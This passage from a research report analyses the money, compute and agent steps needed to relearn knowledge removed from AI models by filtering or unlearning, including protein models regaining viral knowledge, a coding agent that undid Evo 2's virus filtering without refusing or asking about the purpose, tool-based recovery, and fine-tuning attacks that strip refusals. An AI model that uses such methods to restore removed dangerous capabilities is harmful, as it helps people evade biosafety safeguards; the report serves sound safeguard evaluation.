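Finzi and colleagues conclude that the standard definitions fail here because they assume unlimited computing power. For a learner with limited computing power, computation can create usable information, which is also why synthetic data can help. They propose a measure of the structure that such a learner extracts from data. Their rough estimate of this measure is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, which is almost the same quantity as EDL.

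Language models can work out some facts that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), they did this from hints spread across many documents. One model identified an unnamed city as Paris, and others could tell whether a coin was biased after training only on the results of single flips. The paper presents this as a possible obstacle to censoring dangerous knowledge from training data. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) found that models were poor at combining facts from training into new knowledge, but that the same reasoning was easy when the facts were together in the prompt. Both papers are old for this field, and the limitation matters less now because an agent can retrieve the relevant facts and put them in its own prompt.

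A model that can nearly work out an answer may need very little extra information to reach it. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improved its answers to science, mathematics and coding problems by asking a stronger model yes-or-no questions. It received at most ten answers per problem, and so at most ten bits, about as much information as one founding year. This closed 23 to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38% on harder ones. The small model's weights did not change, and it would need new answers for the next problem.

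Relearning can take a great deal of computation even when the minimum new information required is zero bits. For example, if the key to an intercepted message is short enough to guess, a computer could recover the plan in the message from the coded text with no further information, but this might take longer than anyone has. Working out a removed subject from the science around it can also take a great deal of computation. Where theory leaves several possibilities open, only experiments can decide among them, and each result supplies some of the missing bits at the cost of running the experiment.

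## What relearning costs in money and time

To turn training tokens into money, count the arithmetic operations, work out how long a processor needs for them, and multiply by the rent. Training $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, so

$$\text{hours} = \frac{6ND}{3600\,uR}, \qquad \text{cost} = \text{hours} \times p$$

where $R$ is the most operations the processor can do in a second, $u$ is the share of that speed it reaches in practice (its utilisation), and $p$ is the hourly rent. The H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for training, peaks at 989 trillion operations a second. It spends part of its time waiting for data, so Maiwald and colleagues assume a utilisation of 34%, somewhat below the 38 to 43% that Meta reached with its Llama 3 models. An H100 then does about $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations an hour. At 4 dollars an hour, one exaFLOP, which is $10^{18}$ operations,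 costs about 3.30 dollars.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models, which have 6.9 billion weights, by training them on 305 million tokens. One run takes $6 \times 6.9 \times 10^9 \times 3.05 \times 10^8$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$, operations. A single H100 would finish in a little over 10 hours, for about 40 dollars. Maiwald and colleagues reached a similar figure from the reported running time. O'Brien and colleagues reported 17 hours on two H200 chips for all four of their runs, so one run that adjusts every weight takes close to 10 chip-hours, or about 50 dollars at 5 dollars per chip-hour.

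Maiwald and colleagues treat this as the cost of reversing the filter, but the attack it paid for ended without recovering the knowledge. A run a hundred times as long would cost about $4,000. Repeating all of pretraining would cost about $75,000, which is the upper limit on the cost of reversing the filter.

The 10-hour run costs roughly 30 to 70 dollars, depending on the hourly rate for renting an H100. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the median advertised rate in mid-October was 3.53 dollars, compared with 2.74 in actual deals. Amazon's on-demand rate was 6.88 dollars, according to a price list kept by the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

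### Filtering viruses out of protein models

In their own experiments, from October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues did recover the removed knowledge. They trained protein language models of the widely used ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, each on about 315 billion tokens. Training hides 15% of the amino acids in each protein, and the model learns to guess them.

The researchers used four nested filters. The narrowest removes proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the collection). The second extends this to viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus (0.26%), and the third to all viruses (0.88%). The widest also removes non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones (4.8%). At 3 billion weights, the researchers trained only an unfiltered model and one model for each of the two widest filters.

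They tested the models on three tasks. The first was guessing hidden amino acids, scored by loss. The second was predicting how mutations affect a protein, scored by how well the model's ranking of mutations agrees with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The third was predicting which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds.

In the largest model, removing all viral proteins from the training data raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.173, and the widest filter raised it by about 0.26. Loss on non-viral proteins changed by at most 0.008 at any model size. With all viral proteins removed, agreement with laboratory measurements of viral mutations fell by 0.124. Accuracy on viral contacts fell by 2.8 percentage points, while accuracy on non-viral contacts rose slightly. The damage grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster.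 From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral mutations and 99% as much on non-viral mutations.

Filtering affected some viral families much more than others, which the averages don't show. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the extra loss among the viral families with enough test proteins to measure. The unfiltered model predicted this family best, so it had the most accuracy to lose there. On mutations, retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering did any harm. Among models with 650 million weights, the widest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but raised viral loss only 1.6 times as much.

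To undo the filtering, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 1.31 billion tokens on the 434,907 viral proteins they had left out. They counted a model as recovered at the first check where it did as well as the unfiltered model of the same size. Because they checked only every 500 steps, and less often for the largest model, each cost is a range. The table shows recovery from the widest filter on proteins from bacteria-infecting and unclassified viruses. The token counts are calculated from the number of operations they reported.

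| Weights | Operations (exaFLOPs) | Cost (dollars) | Tokens (billions) | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.26 to 0.39 | 0.08 to 0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | 14 to 15 | 0.92 to 1.05 | 0.29 to 0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | 47 to 79 | 0.79 to 1.31 | 0.25 to 0.42% |

The two smallest models had recovered by the first check, at a cost of a few cents. Other abilities cost less to recover. Recovery on viral mutations cost 16 to 23 dollars at 3 billion weights. Filtering had done the most damage on proteins from human-infecting viruses, but every model recovered there by the first check, and reaching that check cost about 8 dollars at the largest size. The 79-dollar figure is therefore closer to a worst case for the attacker than to a typical price.

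Relearning slightly worsened performance on non-viral proteins. At 650 million weights, loss on these proteins had risen by 0.011 to 0.026 by the time viral performance recovered, so the model gave each correct amino acid up to about 2.6% less probability. Filtering had changed non-viral loss by less than that. But the fine-tuning had closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 on the worst-affected viral proteins, so few attackers would mind the small loss in non-viral performance. The recovered model was also as good a starting point for further work as the unfiltered one. When the researchers trained the 3-billion-weight models on laboratory measurements, the recovered model ended within 0.001 of the unfiltered one on viral mutations.

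Training the filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins alone restored part of its lost ability, raising its score on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214. That gain equals 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, for 150,000 steps compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when training stopped, so longer training would probably have made filtering look stronger. They also used the same fine-tuning step size for every model size, which may have made recovery look more expensive than it needs to be. No one has worked out how a change in any of these scores translates into a risk of harm.

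### Whether bigger models are relatively harder to restore

Maiwald and colleagues report that the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery grows with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford had found that it shrinks. In the protein results, the share clearly rises between 150 and 650 million weights, but the ranges for 650 million and 3 billion overlap, so it may have risen or fallen between those sizes.

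The teams also used different amounts of pretraining text. Every protein model had the same 315 billion tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more. Suppose two models, one ten times the size of the other, each need 10 million tokens to recover. If both had the same amount of pretraining text, those tokens are the same share of pretraining for both. If the larger model had ten times as much text, its share is a tenth of the smaller one's, even though the attacker trains each model on the same number of tokens.

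This could explain the whole disagreement. Increasing the protein models from 150 to 650 million weights, a factor of 4.3, multiplied the tokens needed for recovery by between 2.3 and 4. If the pretraining text had also grown 4.3 times and nothing else had changed, recovery tokens would have fallen as a share of that text, as Rathi and Radford found. But something else would probably have changed, because a model that trains on more text has a larger gap to close. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover on fewer tokens. The larger models did learn more from each step, but they also had a larger gap to close.

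The dispute doesn't affect the cost for the models tested so far, because training more weights costs more per token, but it matters for guesses about much larger models. If a developer spends $100 million on pretraining, a share of 0.25 to 0.42% is $250,000 to $420,000, while the 0.0005% that Glarou and Jaggi measured for document filtering is $500. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle at larger scale, but their overlapping ranges only weakly support extrapolating that far.

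### Data, skill and failed runs

If an engineer's time costs 100 dollars an hour, the 40-dollar run costs as much as 24 minutes of work. The formula therefore probably leaves out most of the cost of relearning.

An experiment described by GovAI gives some idea of the difference. In March 2026, one of its researchers, an AI engineer with no background in biology, set out to undo the data filtering on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data. A coding agent, Claude Code, did most of the work. The project took a weekend and about 760 dollars of computing, plus perhaps 100 dollars for the agent. The version of Evo 2 used had seven billion weights, almost as many as O'Brien and colleagues' models. At 4 dollars an hour, 760 dollars would pay for 190 hours on an H100, compared with 10 hours for the run priced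 above.

The two runs used different data, so the comparison is rough, but some of the extra money went on things the formula leaves out. The researcher first had the agent practise on viruses that infect bacteria. A later run of about eight hours failed. The agent had found and removed a faulty record in the data, but the rented machine's disk was too small, so the researcher had to start again on another machine. The fix was not passed on to the new copy of the agent, which prepared the data without it. After the run failed, the agent needed several rounds of debugging to find its own mistake.

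Even after spending 860 dollars, the researcher had not shown that the model had recovered the removed knowledge. The model became much better at predicting the sequences it had trained on, but its improvement on unseen sequences was too small, and measured on too few of them, to be statistically significant. The researcher had stopped training while the loss was still falling.

Obtaining data can cause the longest delay. Maiwald and colleagues exclude the cost of finding and preparing data from their estimate, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. In GovAI's experiment, an earlier team had deliberately withheld its dataset, but this delayed the agent only briefly because it could assemble a similar one from public records. When nobody has published the data, the delay may have no limit. GovAI estimates that training AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure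 model, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices. The public collection of protein structures it learned from had cost about $12 billion and taken decades to build.

The skill required is harder to measure. An expert in computational biology had needed several weeks for the work that the engineer and the agent did in a weekend. But the expert did not have the training code that another team published later, so the difference isn't entirely due to the agent. The engineer also had some experience with AI. Someone who had never trained a model would have had to learn how or find a helper, and recruiting a helper carries a risk of exposure that paying a rental bill does not.

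### What lowers the price

Computing gets cheaper over the years, though not steadily. GovAI estimates that training AlphaFold 2 on modern hardware would cost about 50,000 dollars, a twentieth of the 2021 figure. Some of that saving comes from faster training methods. The estimate assumes a rental price of 2 dollars an hour, and at 4 dollars it would be about 83,000. Rental prices have recently risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in April 2026, and IntuitionLabs found one provider charging 3.99 dollars per H100-hour in October for a machine that had cost 2.99 in 2025. These changes make little difference to an attack that costs under 100 dollars.

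Help from AI matters more, because it reduces the larger part of the cost. The GovAI team thought that the agent had done all the hard parts. It found and processed the data, adapted the training code and monitored the runs, and it never refused or asked what the work was for. When it got stuck on a technical problem that the engineer didn't understand, the engineer only had to encourage it to keep trying. The engineer's main contributions were renting the machines and asking the right questions after the failed run, and agents are likely to need less help with both as they improve.

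For open-weight models, the cost also has to be paid only once, because whoever restores the removed knowledge can post the new weights for everyone else to download for free. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a single modification can give many users a compromised model. If 1,000 people share the result of a 79-dollar run, it costs about 8 cents each. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A relearning cost that deters 999 people out of 1,000 gives little protection if the last one pays it and publishes the result. When a company sells fine-tuning on its own servers, the restored model stays there, so every attacker has to pay and get past the company's checks.

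Sharing is less of a problem for the largest models. Tse and colleagues argue that serving and fine-tuning these models takes substantial compute and expertise, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. By the formula, training a model with a trillion weights on 305 million tokens would cost about 6,000 dollars, or less for the many large models that use only some of their weights on each token. A small group could afford that, but would find it harder to set up the many chips that must work together for the run. People who get a shared copy don't have to repeat the fine-tuning, but they still need expensive hardware to run the model unless someone offers it as a service.

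### Whether a small cost deters anyone

When the University of Oxford (2025) announced O'Brien and colleagues' results, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The protein results show that this depends heavily on the data used in that training. Once Maiwald and colleagues had the right data, they restored their largest model for less than 80 dollars.

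Removing knowledge can be useful even when relearning it takes only modest money and time, because many people who might misuse a model will not put much effort into it. Someone who downloads a model, asks it a dangerous question and gets nonsense may give up. Some who persist will lack the skill to retrain the model or will make a mistake they can't diagnose. The GovAI paper acknowledges that filters slow down or deter attackers without blocking them. Rathi and Radford, who think that retraining a filtered model is still quite expensive for an adversary, recommend filtering as one of several safeguards.

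Combining safeguards helps because the fractions of attackers who get past each one multiply. If a filter stops 80% of would-be attackers, and a separate check on people who order laboratory materials stops 80% of the rest, only 4% get past both. But if anyone publishes a relearned copy of the model, the filter stops nobody and 20% get through. The filter then only delays attackers until the copy appears, which could take weeks if an expert has to make it by hand and a few days if an agent can do it.

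The argument against relying on such a cost is that the people it stops were probably not going to succeed anyway. Anyone determined enough to cause serious biological harm would have to spend far more than 80 dollars and a weekend. They may also avoid the cost of relearning by choosing another model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, found safeguards on just 1.4% of the biological models it surveyed, excluding large language models. GovAI's researchers considered their experiment safe to publish partly because other public models already outperformed the relearned Evo 2 on some of the tasks relevant to misuse. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* likewise concludes that filtering is a weak safeguard on its own.

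The critics seem right that relearning costs too little to stop anyone who already has the data and the skill. They are less clearly right about filtering, because its protection depends much more on whether the attacker can get the data. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, performance suffered mainly on those families, so what the model learned from the others did not make up for the missing data. They and researchers at GovAI recommend controlling access to the most sensitive datasets. This can do little about sequences already public, but for new data it could create an obstacle that cheaper chips would not reduce. Coding agents would not reduce it much either, unless they could piece the data together from other published sources.

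## Relearning measured in an agent's steps

An agent can learn a subject without any change to its model's weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that learns unfamiliar puzzle games by making a few moves at a time. It keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out, and uses them as it keeps playing. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, yet the agent scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark for this kind of learning.

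When measured by training, a filtered model's relearning cost would be the same whether the agent built around it had a search engine, a laboratory or no tools at all.

### Counting steps

An interaction step is one action by an agent together with the observation it gets back, such as a search and its results. An agent's relearning cost is the expected number of steps before the whole system of model, memory and tools reaches the recovery threshold. If $P_k$ is the system's score on the forget domain after $k$ steps and $q$ is the threshold, then

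$$T = \min\{\,k : P_k \ge q\,\}, \qquad \text{relearning cost} = \mathbb{E}[T]$$

This is the hitting time counted in steps instead of updates. To find $P_k$, a tester can pause the agent after $k$ steps and question a copy, so that the original learns nothing from the test.

The average has a drawback. If even one run in a hundred never reaches the threshold, $T$ is infinite for that run, and so is the average. It is safer to report a recovery curve, which gives the share of runs that have reached the threshold after each number of steps. When the average is finite, it can be calculated from the curve:

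$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \sum_{k \ge 0} \Pr(T > k)$$

The curve is also more useful if the agent has a limited number of steps. If someone will notice an attack after ten failed attempts, only the first ten steps of the curve matter.

A step count means little unless the tester describes the conditions. An agent with a search engine that covers the removed documents may relearn the knowledge in one step, while an agent with only a calculator may never relearn it, so the tester has to list the tools and the sources they reach. The tester also has to say what the agent observes after each action, because the agent learns more from an experiment that shows which part went wrong than from one that simply fails. If several copies of the agent work at once, the report should give both the total number of steps and the elapsed time.

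The number of steps also depends on whether the agent saves its results. If 1,000 questions on the removed subject take two searches each, an agent that saves nothing needs 2,000 steps each time it answers them. An agent that saved notes needs at most 1,000 steps the second time, one lookup per question, and none if the notes fit in its prompt. Other agents can use the same notes, so one agent can relearn the subject for all of them, just as one set of restored weights can be shared.

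Steps also differ in size. A search may take a second and a laboratory experiment may take a week, so a single step count that includes both would be hard to interpret.

### Looking up what the weights have lost

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, measured how much of an unlearned subject comes back when the model can use tools. In their main experiments, they applied the unlearning method NPO to Qwen-3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters. They tested it with questions about Harry Potter from MUSE Books and about 100 public figures from the RWKU benchmark. A higher score means the reply contains more of the correct answer.

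| Model | MUSE Books | RWKU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.9 | 57.7 |
| Unlearned | 9.7 | 44.6 |
| Unlearned, with tools | 29.8 | 68.6 |
| Original, with tools | 43.3 | 74.6 |
| Unlearned, with a second training stage and tools | 15.8 | 47.5 |

On RWKU, the unlearned model with tools did better than the original without them. But tools help the original too, so it is fairer to compare the two models when both have tools. With tools, the unlearned model reached 69% of the original's score on MUSE Books and 92% on RWKU. For a model twice the size, unlearning cut the RWKU score from 58.2 to 28.3 without tools, but only from 86.7 to 86.0 with them.

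The researchers also ran the unlearned four-billion-parameter model inside the agent software with every tool switched off. It scored 45.8 on RWKU, so nearly all of the rise from 44.6 to 68.6 depended on the tools.

These included web search, Wikipedia, passages from the Harry Potter books and a database of summaries about famous people, so the answers were easy to find. In the examples Chen and colleagues print, one or two searches were enough. When asked who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*, the unlearned model gave "R. L. Stewart" without tools and the correct answer, H. P. Lovecraft, after a search.

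Some of the recovered knowledge may still have been in the weights. When asked where Stephen King was born, the unlearned model on its own replied that Robert Louis Stevenson was born in Edinburgh. The agent searched, reported that it had found no birthplace, and then correctly answered Portland, Maine, citing "general knowledge". The search seems to have prompted the model to recall a suppressed fact. A tester who looks only at final scores would count this as recovery through tools.

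The score of 68.6 also understates what the tools could supply, because the agent used them on only 77% of the questions about forgotten people. When the researchers added an instruction to search before answering, the agent searched every time and scored 89.9.

### Training an agent not to look

The second training stage in the table uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. The agent practises with simulated tools, and another model grades each complete run. The agent earns 1 point for a safe refusal. It loses half a point for searching for the forgotten subject, even if it finds nothing, and 2 points for giving the answer. On other subjects it earns points for correct answers and sensible use of tools, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

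This removed most of what tools had added to the unlearned model's scores. It lowered the score on related questions about RWKU's public figures from 60.6 to 55.8 and did little harm to what the model should remember about the books.

The method makes the agent less likely to search for the answer or give it, but the sources still contain it. After the second stage, the agent still used a tool on 64% of the questions about people it was trained to forget. In the Lovecraft example, it searched, named the wrong author, and claimed that "external knowledge" confirmed this. Whoever runs the agent can ignore its reply and read the search results directly.

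Prompts that forced the agent to search raised its RWKU score from 47.5 to at most 59.6, so the training held up fairly well against them. It would probably hold up less well against fine-tuning, because the model has learned something close to an ordinary refusal. Restricting the tools seems more dependable for a company that runs the agent on its own servers, but Chen and colleagues were concerned with released models, whose users choose their own tools.

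### When tools make the agent worse

Results from AUBench, a benchmark that Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, seem to point the other way. The researchers used three methods to make two eight-billion-weight models unlearn ten of the invented authors from *TOFU*, then let the six unlearned models search a local store of author profiles. They scored each answer from 0 to 100% by how many words it shared with the correct one. The average score on the forgotten authors fell from 29.7% to 12.9% when the models could search.

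The average score on the 190 authors the models should have remembered also fell, from 34.9% to 17.3%. The agents had become worse at answering questions of any kind, so this result is not good evidence that tools help a model forget. Agents built on Qwen3-8B left between 24% and 58% of their answers blank. Those built on Llama-3.1-8B almost always answered, but their answers were worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that the search results conflicted with what unlearning had left in the weights. But they tested the original models only without tools, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from unlearning and how much from the way the agents used the search tool.

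Putting relevant stored notes about the authors into the prompt worked much better. The average score on the remembered authors rose from 34.9% to 56.8%, and five of the six models also did better on the forgotten ones. Of the three Qwen3-8B models, one had the lowest score on forgotten authors when it worked alone, at 16.8%, but the highest with both notes and search, at 36.9%, although it searched on only 0.5% of the questions. A developer who tested only the weights would therefore have picked the version that leaked most in use.

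The paper gives conflicting accounts of what the notes and the profile store contained. Its description of how the researchers built the benchmark implies that they covered all 200 authors, but according to a note to one figure, the forgotten authors were missing. If so, searching could not have recovered them. One example suggests that they were present. With notes, one model wrote that the forgotten author Raven Marais's mother was a zoologist, a detail it had left out when working alone. With search instead of notes, it described a different person's childhood.

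The store contained profiles of the remembered authors on either account, but the agents still failed to use them. AUBench is therefore poor evidence that unlearning still works when tools are added. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores on remembered authors limit what anyone can conclude about recovery through tools.

The two studies reach different results mainly because their agents differed in what they could find and how well they could use it. Chen and colleagues asked about world-famous people and books, gave the agent several ways to look them up, and found that tools helped even the original models. In AUBench, the agents had one local source on people who appear nowhere else, and they did worse with it than without it. Both teams used small models, and today's leading agents handle tools far better, so Chen and colleagues' results are probably the better guide to what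 an unlearned model can do in practice.

Both studies report how often the agents used a tool at all, but neither gives a recovery curve, so they don't show how much a second or a fifth search adds. A curve would also have to include the original model with the same tools, for comparison. If the original model's agent finds answers in 1.5 searches on average and the unlearned model's agent needs 2, unlearning has added half a search, even if both end with the same score.

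The difference could be larger for specialised subjects if Casper and colleagues are right that a model lacking knowledge of a field may search it badly. By contrast, a question about Stephen King's birthplace already contains the words to search for.

### Finding out by trial

An agent that cannot look something up has to experiment. Suppose it has to open a lock with six positions and ten choices for each, a million possible sequences in all. The lock opens only when all six choices are right, and a failed try gives no information about which ones were. On average, the agent needs about 500,000 tries if it never repeats a failed sequence, and a million if it guesses at random and keeps no record. At one minute a try, 500,000 tries take about 347 days.

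If the agent already knows three of the positions, only a thousand sequences are left. It needs about 500 tries on average, which take a little over eight hours. A filter that removed the agent's knowledge of those three positions would multiply the average number of tries by a thousand, even though the agent never knew the other three.

A thousand copies of the agent, each trying a different thousand sequences, would also open the lock in about eight hours on average without knowing any of the positions. Together they would still make about 500,000 tries. They would also need a thousand identical locks, because a lock can test only one sequence at a time. Providing that many is easy if the lock is software that the agents can copy, and much harder if each try needs a laboratory.

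Better feedback saves far more time. If the lock clicks whenever the agent gets the next position right, the agent can settle one position before moving to the next. This takes at most 60 tries and about 30 on average, or about half an hour. Knowing three positions in advance would then save only about 15 minutes, compared with nearly a year for the silent lock.

Filtering should therefore add the most steps to tasks where a failed attempt doesn't show what went wrong. In programming, error messages often point to the faulty line. A long laboratory procedure that gives a result only at the end offers little such guidance, unless the experimenter can check the intermediate stages.

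Partial knowledge also matters when failed attempts have serious consequences. If the silent lock jams permanently after ten wrong tries, an agent that knows nothing has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it, while an agent that knows three positions has a 1 in 100 chance. The average number of tries is infinite for both, so only the recovery curve shows the difference.

### What theory says about trial and error

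Reinforcement learning research has results for both kinds of lock. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) proves that an agent needs at least on the order of $A^{m-1}$ attempts if each attempt has $m$ steps, each step has $A$ choices, and the agent observes nothing informative before the last step. With ten choices and seven steps, that is a million, the same as for the silent lock. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) constructs a more elaborate lock that stays hard to learn even if the agent can restart from partway through.

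The picture is much better for an agent that can observe what situation it is in after every step. Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give a standard result for this case. Let $S$ be the number of possible situations, $A$ the number of choices in each, and $H$ the number of steps in one attempt. The agent should end up with a way of acting whose average score is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, and should succeed in this with high probability. For some environments, any method needs at least on the order of

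$$\frac{S A H^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

attempts, leaving out constants and logarithms. Dann and Brunskill also give a method that never needs more than roughly $S$ times as many.

If the number of situations stays the same, doubling the length of the task multiplies this figure by four, whereas lengthening the silent lock from six positions to twelve multiplies the number of tries by a million.

A developer could not use such a formula to guarantee that an agent will need many attempts, because the lower limit holds for the hardest environments of a given size, and most real tasks are easier. The limit also assumes that the agent starts with no idea which environment it is in, whereas a language model has a great deal of general knowledge, even after filtering.

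### Benchmarks that count actions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a benchmark that measures how efficiently an agent learns something new by trial. Each of its games shows a grid of coloured cells. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Ten people tried each game, and the score for a level compares the agent with one of the better human players:

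$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $h$ is the number of actions the person took and $a$ the number the agent took. Credit for beating the person is capped. If the person took 10 actions and the agent 100, the agent scores 1%. Apart from the easy opening levels, the designers meant to exclude any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, so an agent has to learn from what it observes.

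The best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports corresponding scores of 70.3% and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in December. In July, OpenAI had tripled an earlier model's score by keeping its reasoning and compressing long histories (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). These software changes involved no retraining, so a step count can depend heavily on what the software around the model keeps.

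None of these results comes from a filtered model, but the benchmark could help test one. Its games deliberately avoid language and outside knowledge, so a model trained without text about viruses should do about as well on them as one trained with it. If it does, the filter has left its general ability to learn by trial intact. That is good for ordinary users, but it also means that only the missing knowledge slows the agent down when it experiments in the removed subject.

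To measure that slowdown, researchers would need new games in which knowledge of a harmless forget domain helps. If that domain were medicine, the agent might have to diagnose simulated patients by ordering tests. A filtered and an unfiltered model would play the same games with the same tools. If the unfiltered model needed 40 actions and the filtered one 120, filtering would have tripled the amount of experimenting. For one of its games, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper plots the level each human player had reached against the number of actions taken. The same plot for the two models would be close to the recovery curve missing from the unlearning studies.

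ARC Prize's scoring would have to change for this use. It stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, mainly to save money. An agent that would have needed six times the human number therefore gets the same zero as one that would never have finished, and that difference is important for a safeguard. Squaring the ratio between the two action counts is also unhelpful here, because a developer wants to know the ratio itself.

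The benchmark also counts only actions that affect the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that reasoning and calculation on the agent's own computer don't count, so an agent can use fewer actions by thinking for longer. When GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only its notes, it scored 38.6% at medium reasoning and 62.7% at the highest level. The total cost fell from $48,090 to $26,098 because a game that takes fewer moves also takes fewer calls to the model.

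If reasoning didn't count as steps, the step count would leave out part of the work a filtered model does to relearn a subject. An agent might work out much of the removed subject by long calculation, or read about it in files on its own machine, and then need very few actions in the game. A tester should therefore count each file the agent opens as a step and report the agent's compute use along with the number of steps.

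## Why the true cost may be lower than the measured one

Suppose one attacker restores a model's removed knowledge for 500 dollars, and another spends 5,000 dollars and fails. The relearning cost is at most 500 dollars, because it is the least that any learner needs. The failure does not raise that figure, since it shows only that one method did not work within one budget. If $\tau_{\mathfrak{A}}$ is the least cost over the family $\mathfrak{A}$ of learners that attackers might use, then

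$$\text{a success at cost } C \text{ shows that } \tau_{\mathfrak{A}} \le C, \qquad \text{but a safety claim needs } \tau_{\mathfrak{A}} \ge B$$

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the relearning cost, but a safety claim needs a lower bound. As testers try more methods, the lowest known cost can fall but not rise, so published costs tend to be too high.

The measured cost is an upper bound on the true cost, but researchers describe measured harm as a lower bound. O'Brien and colleagues write that attacks like theirs "can only offer a lower bound" on a model's worst behaviour, meaning that the model can behave at least that badly.

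The choice of step size can decide whether an attack succeeds. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked the strictly filtered model released by O'Brien and colleagues. With a step size of 0.00001, 510 updates raised its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 41% to only 48%. With a step size three times as large, its accuracy passed their recovery threshold of 60% after about 126 updates. That threshold is higher than the 53% the unfiltered model scores without further training. A tester who tried only the smaller step size could have reported that the model resisted all 510 updates. O'Brien and colleagues used a step size between these two, although their attack also had a different length and they measured recovery differently.

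### Attacks that keep going

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested the simplest way to strengthen an attack, which is to train for longer. They first reviewed fifteen defences against people who fine-tune a safe open-weight model into a harmful one, and found four basic designs:

- Some defences train the model to keep refusing when its weights or internal states change slightly.
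- Some scramble the model's internal states on harmful requests, much as RMU does.
- Some simulate a short attack during training and teach the model to withstand it, or to break down under it.
- Some tie harmful answers to useful ones, so that fine-tuning for harm also damages the model's general ability.

In each design, the developer has to guess how the attacker will change the weights. Nothing holds the attacker to that guess after release.

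The researchers then applied six of the defences to four chat models with seven or eight billion weights. They attacked each defended model by fine-tuning it on 9,000 harmful requests with answers, making three passes over the data in 3,375 updates. They did this with each of three step sizes, for 72 attacks in total. Another model scored the replies to 1,000 new harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how helpful they were. The researchers also measured general ability with 600 ordinary questions.

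All 72 attacks left the model more harmful than it was at release, raising its harmfulness score by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1 at the largest step size, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference by the end of the attack.

The count of 72 makes the results sound more uniform than they are, because it includes any increase, and the smallest was only 0.022. A defence called VAA kept Zephyr's score below 0.07 throughout, but Zephyr with VAA answered only 43% of the ordinary questions correctly before the attack, compared with 66% without it. On Qwen3, an attack on the same defence brought the harm score to 0.241 but cut general ability from 46% to 26%, about the level of guessing, so the attacker would have gained little. The researchers ran each attack only once, and they point out that three passes are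 a limited budget, so a longer attack might still defeat VAA on Zephyr.

These results are mainly about refusals. The models still had the knowledge to answer many harmful requests, so the attack only had to stop them from refusing. One of the six defences was an unlearning method designed for biology, but Zloczower and colleagues used it to suppress harmful replies. They tested none of the defences that scramble internal states. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how quickly a model would learn facts it never had. Their explanation for why protection wears off doesn't apply to filtering, which doesn't require guessing how the attacker will change the weights.

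An attacker still has the advantage of choosing how long to train after the developer has released the model and can no longer respond. A filtered model that resists 305 million tokens of fine-tuning might learn the filtered material after another 305 million, and the first attack took little enough compute to repeat many times.

### What a whole curve adds

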